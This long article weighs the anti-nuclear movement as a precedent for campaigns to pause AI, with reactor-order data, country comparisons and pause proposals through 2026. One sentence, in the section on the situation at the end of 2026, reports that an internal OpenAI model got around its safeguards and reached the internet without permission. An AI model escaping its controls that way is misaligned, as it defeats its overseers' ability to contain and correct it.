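# The anti-nuclear movement as a precedent for AI pause coalitions

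## Nuclear power's stall and the proposals to pause AI

The anti-nuclear movement, which opposed nuclear power plants, began in the United States around 1960 and spread through Western Europe in the 1970s. Over the same decades, utilities in much of the West went from ordering reactors in large numbers to ordering almost none. Since 2023, other campaigners have asked governments to halt development of more powerful artificial intelligence, and both they and their critics cite the nuclear case as a precedent.

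### The forecast and the stall

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency that then promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors, projected that nuclear plants would supply 55.8% of American electricity by 2000. Its earlier projections were even higher. The actual share reached about 20% in the late 1980s, a little over a third of the forecast, and has stayed there. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay on whether governments could stop AI, gives both figures and credits the forecast to a New York Times article of March 1973. Because the agency's job included promoting reactors, it had reason to forecast generously, so the gap may overstate how much more nuclear electricity the country would otherwise have generated.

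No American utility finished a reactor begun after 1978 until 2023, when the owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia completed its third unit. Utilities continued to finish reactors they had started earlier, which is why the nuclear share of electricity kept rising through the 1980s. One of these, Watts Bar Unit 2 in Tennessee, took from 1973 to 2016 to build. Construction of Vogtle 3 began only in 2013, so for some 35 years American utilities started almost no reactors that they went on to finish.

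In *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), a report for AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger calls the American situation almost a de facto moratorium, in which a technology stays legal but rules or costs stop almost all new building. Germany instead adopted a phase-out, a political decision to close working plants by a set date. Heninger attributes the American stall mainly to safety rules that grew stricter until new plants became too expensive. How much the protesters contributed is disputed.

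### The campaigns against power plants

Protest against nuclear plants is about as old as commercial plants. In 1958 residents of Bodega Bay, a fishing village fifty miles north of San Francisco, began to fight the utility Pacific Gas & Electric's plan to build a reactor on the headland, close to the San Andreas Fault. The company gave up in 1964, when it was already digging the foundations. Some histories date the movement from this fight. Similar local groups formed elsewhere, and organisations such as Friends of the Earth and the Union of Concerned Scientists took up the cause nationally. In 1976 California barred new reactors until the problem of radioactive waste was solved.

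The German movement also started with one site. In February 1975 people from the wine-growing country around Wyhl, a village in the south-west, occupied the land where a utility planned to build a nuclear plant. Police removed them after two days, but a few days later a crowd of nearly 30,000 took the site back, and the utility never built the plant. Activists across West Germany and beyond copied the method. In the spring of 1977 members of the Clamshell Alliance in New Hampshire occupied the site of the Seabrook plant, and police arrested 1,414 people. Occupation did not work everywhere, though, and Seabrook's owners eventually finished one of their two planned reactors and began selling its power in 1990.

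On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered a partial meltdown. Almost 200,000 people gathered in New York that September, and on 14 October a demonstration in Bonn, then the West German capital, drew an estimated 100,000 to 150,000. New reactor construction in the United States had already stalled before the accident, and it was decades before builders started another reactor that they would finish. Even after the accident, as Heninger points out, the American campaigners never defeated nuclear power outright in national politics. The largest single act of civil disobedience came in September 1981, when police made over 1,900 arrests during a ten-day blockade of the Diablo Canyon plant in California.

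Two later accidents had more direct political effects in Europe. The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, in April 1986 spread radioactive contamination over large parts of Germany and hardened opinion against nuclear power there. Italy held a referendum the following year. The anti-nuclear side won between 70% and 80% of the vote on each of three technical questions, and Italy had shut all four of its plants by 1990. A later Italian government tried to return to nuclear power but lost a second referendum in 2011, with 94% voting against.

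That second vote came three months after an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. Around the turn of the century, a German coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had decided to phase out nuclear power slowly. The Greens had grown partly out of the protests of the 1970s. Angela Merkel's government reversed the decision, but after Fukushima and very large demonstrations, she ordered the plants closed by 2022. The last one shut in April 2023. Heninger compares Fukushima to a warning shot, an accident short of catastrophe that turns public and political opinion against a technology. The Japanese government has confirmed one death from radiation, although the evacuation killed many more people.

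Opposition to nuclear weapons has a separate, older history. Large protests began in Japan after March 1954, when fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test fell on the crew of a fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. In Britain the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament organised its first march to the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston in 1958, and in 1961 about 50,000 American women marched in 60 cities. These campaigners wanted governments to disarm, or at least to stop testing, and they got part of what they wanted in 1963, when a treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Opponents of power plants instead faced utilities, licensing boards and local courts, and could win one site at a time. The two movements shared many members, above all in West Germany, and general histories often treat them as one. Here "anti-nuclear movement" means only the campaigns against power plants.

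### What an AI pause would stop

An AI pause is a halt, by agreement or law, to the training of systems more powerful than those that already exist, for a fixed or open-ended period. Training a large AI model means running enormous amounts of data through many thousands of specialised chips, often for months, while software adjusts the model's internal numbers. During a pause, people could go on using existing models, a stage that engineers call inference. Most proposals set the limit by the computing power used in training, because large stocks of advanced chips are hard to hide. Under these proposals, governments would monitor those chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement.

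The idea of pausing AI reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs to immediately stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed the letter, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026). The signatories added that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not act. None of the leading labs stopped.

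That autumn Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Nearly all the participants thought advanced AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant. Nobody defended the six-month pause proposed in the letter. Labs would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large training run anyway, and chips would keep improving in the meantime. This could create a compute overhang, in which computing power accumulates unused during a pause and allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Some participants preferred a short pause just before systems became dangerous, lasting no longer than the more careful countries' lead over the others. Others wanted training to wait until there was a regulator to test new models, and a few wanted an indefinite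 worldwide stop.

Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argued against all of these. She expected researchers to move to countries outside the agreement, with the least careful moving first, and labs inside it to find ways around the definition of a forbidden model. In the comments on her post, one participant objected that he had asked governments to monitor computing power, enforce existing law and begin building an international regime, and that none of these steps was a pause. Gerald Monroe took the spread of nuclear weapons as evidence that a pause could not hold, while David Manheim pointed to arms-control treaties that had done some good. Holly Elmore, who was by then leading protests outside Meta's office in San Francisco and went on to run PauseAI US, argued for taking the case to the public.

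PauseAI itself, a separate organisation with different leaders, also dates from 2023. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Da Rui and Fournes describe its demand as a pause on advanced general-purpose AI, "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty". They reported groups in more than 15 countries, a total budget of under $600,000 over three years, and enough funds to last until October 2026. In their theory, a triggering event plays a large part in bringing about a treaty, and an organised movement must be ready to use it. PauseAI's largest protest by then, in London, had 300 participants. The 1979 protest in Bonn had at least three hundred times as many, but the German movement had already spent several years occupying sites and could point to an accident six months earlier.

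### Where the proposals stand at the end of 2026

No government has imposed such a pause, and the governments of the United States and China have both refused to slow AI by regulation, as Nautilus reported in November 2026. But the companies' position has changed. In June Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced models. *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), a blog post that quotes the sentence, adds that a pause by competitors is convenient for a company whose billions of dollars in revenue would continue. In September OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models for a time, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission.

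Both companies went further on 30 November but stopped short of a pause. Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (2026), it will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build better ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). He argued that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. But he does want the law to block the training or release of models that pass set capability levels without matching safeguards. Such a rule could delay a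 particular model for a long time, so his "slowdown" is closer to a regulatory pause than the word suggests.

On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limiting how far the intelligence of future systems may exceed that of people, and relaxing the limits as confidence in safety grows. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, which they suggest basing partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Standard noted that there is no agreement yet on where to set such limits or who would enforce them.

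*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported on 23 September that Senator Bernie Sanders and fellow lawmakers had introduced legislation to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The ban is narrower than a pause because it targets superintelligent systems rather than every more powerful model, but much broader because it has no end date.

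The most detailed plan for an actual pause came in early October from more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere, who call it a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips that can run approved existing ones. States would then phase out the older chips, and the halt would last perhaps ten years. *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* (Mint, 2026), by members of the group, argues that the pause is enforceable because chipmaking depends on so few firms. A single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on one German firm, Zeiss, for its mirrors. The article concedes that a small model trained on one computer may be undetectable, but argues that going well beyond today's frontier would take hundreds of thousands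 of chips for months or years, and that a cheat would have to disguise this as ordinary commercial use. The plan still needs the cooperation of the two governments that have so far refused to slow down.

Diplomacy is moving more slowly and towards weaker measures. World leaders at the United Nations called in September for pacing AI development. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls on behalf of the Future of Life Institute but wanted practical solutions to follow. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), and an AI summit is due in Geneva in June 2027. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. AP's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reported the plan alongside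 President Trump's written statement that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

### Two readings of the precedent

People on both sides of the debate over a pause accept most of the nuclear history but draw opposite lessons from it. Heninger and *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* both support the view that a similar campaign could stall AI. Reactors were useful and governments wanted them, yet campaigners who began with single sites helped bring construction nearly to a stop, without a police state and while the rest of the economy kept growing. On this view, a pause coalition could do the same to AI, even if its members back a pause or allied restrictions for reasons as different as extinction risk, jobs, artists' rights and local objections to data centres. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that the nuclear case is a warning about what happens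 after such campaigns succeed. Safety rules tend to tighten step by step and rarely loosen, a pattern known as the regulatory ratchet. Restrictions that their supporters meant to be careful and temporary can end up covering a whole industry for decades, leaving people who never had a say in them much worse off.

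## What was stopped, where, and how much the movement caused

Both readings assume that campaigners stopped nuclear power, but how far they did so varies a good deal by country. Writers use "halt" for four outcomes that came about in different ways, and the campaigners' role is much clearer in some than in others.

### Four outcomes that people call a halt

Campaigners stopped Pacific Gas & Electric from building at Bodega Bay, but the company went on to build two reactors at Diablo Canyon, further down the Californian coast. A blocked site is the easiest outcome to credit to protesters, because one can name the group, the plant and the year the company withdrew. But it stops only one plant, and campaigners can limit nuclear construction more widely this way only if they can block most of the sites a utility might choose.

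Congress never voted to end nuclear construction in the United States, and outside a few states such as California, a utility could have applied for permission to build in any year. Yet the federal regulator issued no construction permits between 1980 and 2011, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2011*. Global Energy Monitor's *U.S. nuclear power cancellations outpace existing and future capacity* (2023) puts the cancelled American projects at 172 gigawatts, more than the country's operating, retired and prospective reactors combined. This de facto moratorium is the hardest outcome to explain because it consists of many separate decisions by company boards, each with its own reasons. A later Congress also could not end it by repealing a single law.

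Germany's national government decided twice to phase out nuclear power. No accident prompted the first decision, a slow phase-out law passed by the Social Democrats and Greens. The plant at Stade, on the Elbe, was the first to close under it, in November 2003. In 2010 Merkel reversed the policy and extended the plants' lifetimes, which was expected to earn their owners around €73 billion in extra profits. After the accident at Fukushima on 11 March 2011, she announced a temporary moratorium and an ethics review, and on 17 March the operators shut down seven reactors. One of them, Unterweser, had been the largest reactor in the world when it opened, and it never ran again. The Greens threatened Merkel's party in state elections that spring. The ethics committee recommended a phase-out, and parliament approved it overwhelmingly.

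Vattenfall, a Swedish state-owned utility with German reactors, sought €4.7 billion in compensation for the 2011 decision by Merkel's government to close Germany's nuclear plants. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Germany kept its last three reactors running a few months beyond the deadline, Belgium postponed its own closures, and France increased its investment in nuclear power. AI Impacts points out that rising regulatory costs were enough to prevent any new construction from starting in Germany after 1982. Germany therefore had a de facto moratorium on construction for almost thirty years before the 2011 decision, which ended the operation of existing plants.

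Italy closed its four nuclear plants after a 1987 referendum, although none of the three questions asked voters whether to do so. The questions concerned the state's power to choose sites, payments to districts that accepted plants, and the national utility's part in building reactors abroad. Politicians took the result as a vote against nuclear power. Italians rejected new reactors more directly in a 2011 referendum. In other countries, including Austria, Denmark and Ireland, parliaments have banned nuclear power.

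### Countries that kept building

France expanded nuclear power in the same years despite similar opposition. After the 1973 oil crisis, Pierre Messmer's government announced a plan to generate most of the country's electricity from nuclear power, without a public or parliamentary debate. French campaigners organised large protests but achieved much less than the Germans did. France now gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, compared with about 60% in the Canadian province of Ontario and over 40% in Sweden and Ukraine.

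South Korea's government was working towards a nuclear share of electricity of 60%, but the share stalled at about 30% after Fukushima and a 2013 scandal over counterfeit reactor parts. Yet in the cost comparison that AI Impacts reproduces, South Korea is the only country where building reactors has not become more expensive since 1970. China and India each had more than ten reactors under construction in 2023, although nuclear power still supplied only a small part of their electricity.

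Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, attributes such differences partly to social norms, which he regards as mostly local. Building a reactor is far more acceptable in France than in Italy, and what French companies may do has little effect on what Italian voters will accept. The halt was therefore never global. Campaigners stopped construction in some rich democracies while other states kept building reactors.

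### What governments and companies have reversed since 2024

Governments and companies have recently begun to reverse several of the halts. In September 2024 Constellation announced that it would restart the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island and sell the electricity to Microsoft. The company had closed the reactor in 2019 because it was losing money. In 2025 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission cleared Palisades, a Michigan plant that had shut in 2022, to return to operation. In August 2024 the Swiss government proposed lifting its ban on new plants, and in February 2025 the Italian cabinet approved a draft law that would allow reactors again. Belgium's parliament repealed its 2003 phase-out law in May 2025.

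Taiwan closed its last reactor in May 2025. In a referendum that August, most voters supported restarting it, but turnout was too low for the result to count. By 2026, only Germany and Lithuania had closed all their working plants and had no active plans to restart or replace them.

A closed reactor can be restarted only while the plant is still standing. Stade and Unterweser are already being dismantled, so a German government that changed its mind now would mostly have to build new reactors, and Germany last began building one in 1982. The Belgian parliament could undo its phase-out with one vote because several of the country's reactors were still running.

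### American orders and cancellations by year

The American figures allow a fairly clean test of the popular explanation that Three Mile Island killed the industry. The table, drawn from the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, shows how many reactors utilities ordered and cancelled each year and how many construction permits the regulator issued.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits |
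|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 |

Utilities ordered 259 reactors between 1953 and 1978, and none in the following quarter of a century. They eventually cancelled 124 of them. Fifty-three of those cancellations (43%) came by the end of 1978, before the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. (An earlier federal count has 52.) Orders had collapsed even earlier. From 1975 to 1978, utilities ordered 13 reactors and cancelled 37.

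Utilities ordered more reactors in 1973 than in any year before or since. By the end of September 1974 they had deferred 70 of the reactors they had ordered and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. The decline therefore began five years before the Three Mile Island accident, so the accident cannot have started it. Protest remains a possible cause, because campaigners had been fighting individual plants since 1958 and had national organisations by the early 1970s.

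### Demand and money

Utilities themselves mostly blamed the market. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined all 100 cancellations between 1972 and 1982. Where a state commission had already ruled on who should pay for a costly cancellation, the reasons came from its written decision. For the rest, they came from the utility. Lower demand forecasts were cited in 52 cases, trouble raising money in 44, changing or uncertain regulation in 38, and a loss of nuclear power's cost advantage over other fuels in 18. States refused to certify six units. Most cancellations had more than one reason, so the figures total more than 100.

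Demand matters so much because a reactor takes about a decade to license and build, and a utility orders one to meet the demand it expects by then. Until 1972 regional planners expected peak demand to grow by 7% a year or more. At that rate demand doubles in about ten years, and a utility has to double its capacity to meet it. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel costs and electricity prices and set off a recession, and planners lowered their forecasts year after year. By 1982 they expected growth of between 1.8% and 4.2% a year. At 3% a utility needs only about a third more capacity after ten years, so many of the reactors that utilities had ordered were no longer needed.

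The shortage of money made this worse. Private utilities raised 30% of their capital from outside investors in 1965 and 53% in 1980. Over the same period, the yield on A-rated utility bonds rose from 4.7% to 13.4%. A dollar borrowed ten years before a plant opens costs about $1.60 to repay at the lower rate and about $3.50 at the higher one. Regulators generally let a company charge its customers for a plant only once it was producing electricity, so a utility with several half-built reactors could report healthy profits and have very little cash. By 1980 utility shares traded, on average, at 70% of book value. Selling new shares to pay for a reactor therefore left existing shareholders worse off, which gave managers good reason to build as little as they could.

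The Tennessee Valley Authority, a large utility owned by the federal government, could borrow easily but still cancelled four reactors in 1982, citing lower forecasts of demand. Its case helps separate the effect of lower demand from that of a shortage of money.

There are two reasons to be cautious about the utilities' account. First, a state commission let a company recover the cost of an abandoned plant only if it had spent the money prudently, so managers had an interest in blaming events beyond anyone's control, and a national slump in demand was the best of these. Second, the slump affected every kind of power station, yet over the same eleven years utilities cancelled only 39 coal, oil and gas units, with about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. The Energy Information Administration attributed the difference to reactors' longer construction times and to their capital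 costs, which were less predictable than those of coal plants and 30% to 100% higher. But rules and opposition were among the things that made reactors slow and expensive, so this explanation doesn't settle how much the movement contributed.

Other federal investigators reached similar conclusions. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, lists five main reasons for trouble with power plants of all kinds. Slower growth in demand comes first, followed by finance, slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the acceptability of nuclear power, and shortages of materials and skilled workers. A few years later the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, called a new reactor an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider". It had in mind plants such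 as one in Washington State, whose owners had stopped work at 60% completion after spending $2.1 billion.

### Regulation and protest

Only a few of the hundred cases mention campaigners. Residents near Cayuga Lake in New York State opposed a plant that they believed would heat the lake, and environmentalists fought the use of the Hudson River to cool two other units. Four units were stopped because of California's 1976 law. At another site, consumer groups prolonged a delay until the construction permit expired. These cases account for eight units in total.

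If protest had worked only in this direct way, one could attribute less than a tenth of the American stall to it. It is harder to estimate how much of the cost, and of the regulation that utilities complained about, existed because of the protesters. No utility cited regulation as the only reason for a cancellation. The Energy Information Administration did not think regulation alone was enough to cause one directly, but argued that it could do so indirectly, by lengthening construction until a coal plant was cheaper or the company ran out of money. The section on how changing rules raised the cost of reactors explains this mechanism in detail.

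*The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) compares American states and finds that nuclear plants, but not coal plants, cost more to build in states with more environmentalist politics. The coal comparison rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that these states were expensive places to build anything. It can do so because environmentalists of the 1970s worried far less about coal, and some leading ones openly preferred it to nuclear power. The study treats this as suggestive evidence that local opposition raised costs, and that seems right. A state with a strong environmental movement is also likely to have stricter officials and more sympathetic judges, and the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of protesters.

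AI Impacts also leaves open whether activists pushed for stricter safety rules as a deliberate way to slow construction, or whether the Nuclear Regulatory Commission simply had no reason to care if plants were built, since its job was to prevent accidents. Deciding between these explanations would require studying the motives of individual commissioners in the 1960s and 1970s. The delays are ambiguous evidence too. Opponents held up some plants by intervening in licensing hearings, but utilities also postponed construction when they no longer needed the electricity or could not pay for the plants.

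### What the accidents added

The American stall began before the accident at Three Mile Island, but the accident probably deepened it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and demanded evacuation plans for every plant. Utilities cancelled about nine reactors a year from 1974 to 1978 and twelve a year from 1979 to 1982. Until 1979 they had cancelled only reactors they had not started building, but from 1980 to 1982 they abandoned 18 that were already under construction. Interest rates were also very high in those years, so the accident can't be blamed for all of the increase.

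Economists have attributed larger effects to Chernobyl. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, a preliminary draft, find that worldwide growth in the number of plants fell sharply after 1986, especially in democracies, which had the most plants at the time. An earlier version, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, traces the fall to longer construction delays in democracies. As a result, older and less safe plants stayed in use. The slowdown was greater in democracies with large fossil fuel reserves. In the United States, Makarin and colleagues find that donations from fossil fuel interests to congressional candidates rose after the accident and became strongly associated with votes against nuclear power. If they are right, the coal, oil and gas industries were responsible for some of what looks like the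 movement's success.

In *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), a comment on the draft, the economist Alex Tabarrok went further and wrote that Chernobyl ended the construction of nuclear plants in the United States. This is hard to accept, because American utilities had placed no orders for eight years when the reactor exploded, and the regulator had issued its last construction permit in 1979. After 1986 utilities cancelled only seven more reactors, while the regulator licensed 18 to operate at full power over the next ten years. The number of working reactors rose until 1990 and then levelled off, because utilities had finished nearly all the reactors they had not cancelled. Perhaps Chernobyl discouraged them from ordering again, but it cannot have stopped many American plants that would otherwise have opened.

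A similar doubt applies to the international result. West Germany had not started a reactor since 1982, so its nuclear growth would have slowed in the later 1980s even without the Chernobyl accident. The finding that the slowdown was greater in countries with large fossil reserves is harder to explain this way. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (2016) takes the more cautious view that the accident was one factor among several.

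The evidence that nuclear accidents change votes is much better than the evidence that they stop plants. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) compares election results across Swedish municipalities with different levels of caesium from Chernobyl in their soil, adjusting for local opinion of nuclear power before the accident. Voters in areas with more fallout were more likely to choose the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. The comparison is close to an experiment because the weather, not local politics, determined where the fallout landed. Sweden still gets over 40% of its electricity from reactors, however.

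The Fukushima accident cannot by itself explain why governments responded so differently, since they all saw it at the same time. Germany brought its reactor closures forward, and Belgium, Switzerland, Spain and Taiwan were also phasing out their plants by 2023. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some of them, while France carried on much as before.

### Why similar movements had different results

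Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared the anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany. He argued that their success depended less on their size or skill than on two features of the state they faced. The first was how easily outsiders could get their demands into the political system through parties, parliaments or hearings. The second was how well the government could carry out a chosen policy against resistance.

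The French state was closed to campaigners and strong at carrying out policy, so they could neither join the discussion nor obstruct the result. West Germany was also fairly closed, which drove campaigners to occupy sites, but its courts and state governments could hold up national policy, and the outcome was delay and stalemate. The American system was open to campaigners and weak at carrying out policy. They could use licensing hearings, lawsuits and state ballots to slow a plant down at many points without having to win a national vote. Sweden was open and strong, and campaigners there won concessions through the parties and parliament.

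Four countries are too few to test a theory with four categories. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* covers 18 OECD countries in the period before Chernobyl, using statistics as well as case studies. He found that political institutions mattered, but so did public opinion, conflict among the political elite, and whether the movement's goal was achievable. Which of these mattered most depended on the goal. This fits the four kinds of halt. Campaigners may need only determined local opposition and doubts about a fault line to block one site, whereas a phase-out needs a majority in parliament.

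Two other comparisons weaken the case that protest was the main cause. James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) compares the United States, Sweden and France, which had similar plans for nuclear power around 1973 and very different ones a decade later, although all three had anti-nuclear movements. Marco Giugni studied several kinds of protest in the United States, Italy and Switzerland and concluded that movements rarely change policy alone, and do so mainly when they already have public opinion and allies in government on their side.

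Success in blocking plants also made anti-nuclear movements larger and turned the public against nuclear power, according to researchers who compared the movements across Western Europe. The German protests of 1979 and 2011 were partly a result of the campaigners' victory at Wyhl in 1975. Attributing the whole correlation across countries between large protests and few reactors to the protests would therefore overestimate their effect.

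### How much protest added in Germany

Counterfactual influence is the chance of an outcome with the protests minus its chance without them, in percentage points. If Germany's chance of a phase-out was 80% with the protests and would have been 60% without them, the protests' counterfactual influence was 20 points.

Charlie Harrison estimated this number for several cases in a summer research project on whether protests could restrain AI. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. He put it at 10 to 30 points for the German phase-out between 2011 and 2023, 30 to 60 for the campaign that preceded the cancellation of a Harvard geoengineering experiment, and 1 to 15 for the movement against Swedish nuclear weapons. By his estimates, German protesters made a real difference to the phase-out but were not its main cause.

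Harrison's first formula was 100% minus the chance that the restraint would have happened without protests. A reader named Jobst pointed out that this wrongly treats the outcome as certain with the protests, just because it happened. In the example above, the first formula gives 100 minus 60, or 40 points, which is twice the right answer. The error is always the difference between 100% and the chance with protests, so it is largest for surprising outcomes. Harrison accepted the point and changed the definition to the one given above. Another reader then took each of his ranges for a pair of probabilities, one with protests and one without, and he explained that they were ranges for the difference between the two.

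Even the corrected figure doesn't show whether Germany would have closed its plants anyway. Suppose the protests raised the chance of a phase-out by 20 percentage points. If they raised it from 70% to 90%, a phase-out was likely anyway, and only two in nine of the phase-outs that happen with protests depend on them. If they raised it from 5% to 25%, four in five do. These fractions assume that protests never prevent a phase-out that would otherwise have happened. Harrison's range fits either case because he estimated the difference between the two chances, not the chances themselves.

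The answer also depends on how much of the movement one imagines removing. Without the marches of March 2011, Merkel would still have faced Green gains in state elections and a public that had distrusted reactors since Chernobyl, and she might well have done the same thing. Without the whole movement since Wyhl, the Green Party would probably never have entered government, Merkel would have had no phase-out law to weaken in 2010, and it is hard to see why Germany would have reacted to Fukushima differently from France. Harrison defines protest broadly, to include public advocacy and the work of campaign organisations as well as demonstrations. On that definition 10 to 30 points looks low, though it may be too high for the demonstrations of 2011 alone.

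Subtraction is also a poor way to measure the influence of causes that depend on each other. In 2010 the German movement was as large and experienced as any in Europe, but it could not prevent the extension of reactor lifetimes. Six months later, with the Fukushima accident on television every evening, it won more than it had lost. The protests may have raised the chance of a phase-out very little in a year without an accident and a great deal in a year with one. If so, a single figure for their influence averages two quite different situations.

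Harrison said he spent only two to five hours on each case, described himself as uncertain, and asked experts to tell him what he had missed. His range is best read as the informed guess of a sympathetic observer, and is useful mainly because it is neither zero nor anywhere near 100. He also makes at least one factual error, counting Italy among the countries that never introduced nuclear power. Italy closed four plants after its 1987 referendum. Voters there ended an existing industry soon after an accident, so the case might have served his argument better than Germany.

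## The argument that popular coalitions can halt a technology

Harrison made his estimates in response to the claim that nobody can stop a technology as useful as AI. Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, makes this claim in his book *The Coming Wave*. He writes that the option of "saying no, perhaps even just slowing down" isn't there. His main evidence is the history of general-purpose technologies such as printing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and lead to further inventions.

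Rulers have sometimes tried to keep new technologies out. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, the Japanese shoguns closed their country to the outside world for almost 300 years, and imperial China refused British manufactures. All three eventually gave way. Suleyman thinks modern bans are rare and weak because governments enforce them badly, and he cites repeated violations of the ban on chemical weapons. He treats nuclear weapons as a possible exception, though they are extremely hard to build and the world has still come close to nuclear war.

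Suleyman supports government intervention in AI. Rowe (2025), in *FROM THE PAGE*, reprints a passage that defines containment as the ability to control, limit and, if necessary, close down a technology at any stage. According to Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), Suleyman's example of success is the very strict licensing that keeps aircraft safe. But licensing made flying safer while the industry grew, and his plans for AI are similar. He wants an "Apollo programme" for safety research and a requirement that AI companies pay for more of it.

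Harrison replied that even if every useful technology spreads in the end, people can delay it for a long time. The Ottomans took up printing nearly three centuries after Gutenberg, whereas the most detailed plan for an AI pause asks for about ten years. He also thought Suleyman was using the wrong comparison. Individual tinkerers such as Benjamin Franklin and Alexander Graham Bell developed many of the earlier general-purpose technologies, but a few multi-billion-dollar companies are building AI while the United States and China compete. Harrison therefore chose technologies, including nuclear power, that had similar companies and governments behind them and opponents with similar fears.

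### The argument in steps

The case for a pause that people build on nuclear power has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear power had strong commercial and strategic backing.
2. Popular opposition helped to stop it anyway.
3. AI resembles nuclear power in the relevant ways.
4. A popular coalition could therefore win an AI pause.

Harrison gives the fullest version of this argument, and Gideon Futerman made a similar one in WIRED in May 2024. Korzekwa, who drew together the AI Impacts case studies, is more cautious and warns that his writing sounds more confident than he is. He thinks campaigners stop a technology when there is both a social norm against it and rules that a government can enforce. A chief executive who proposed building reactors outside the safety rules would lose his reputation as well as his licence. Korzekwa argues that the world would be much safer if people came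 to see training AI in defiance of regulation as equally villainous.

Nuclear power is the only one of the three AI Impacts cases in which a mass movement played a large part. Climate scientists and small advocacy groups held back geoengineering, the proposal to cool the planet with reflective particles. Medical ethics boards held back human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. These two cases are good evidence that people can turn down a valuable technology, but weak evidence that a popular coalition is the way to do it. Da Rui and Fournes note that governments agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong constituency behind it. They think AI needs such a constituency because companies and governments have much more to gain from continuing to develop it.

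The conclusion can also mean that a popular coalition could halt a technology or that one is likely to. If Suleyman means that no society has ever refused a profitable technology, Germany is probably enough to refute him. But one counterexample is little help to someone deciding whether to give money to a protest group, who needs to know how likely a pause is. Da Rui and Fournes see some practical value even in the weaker conclusion, because the belief that nobody can stop the race is a major reason so few people try. They are right that such a belief can be self-fulfilling, but it could also be true.

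### The money behind reactors and AI

Harrison supports the first premise with the €73 billion in extra profits that German reactor owners expected from the 2010 extension and mostly lost a year later. Few campaigns have cost an industry so much so quickly. But the figure applies to reactors already built, which are far more profitable than new ones. American utilities, facing weak demand and short of money, had been cancelling orders for years by the time campaigners were at their strongest, so the American industry was no longer trying very hard to build. The first two premises are clearly true of the German phase-out but doubtful for the American moratorium, which people cite more often.

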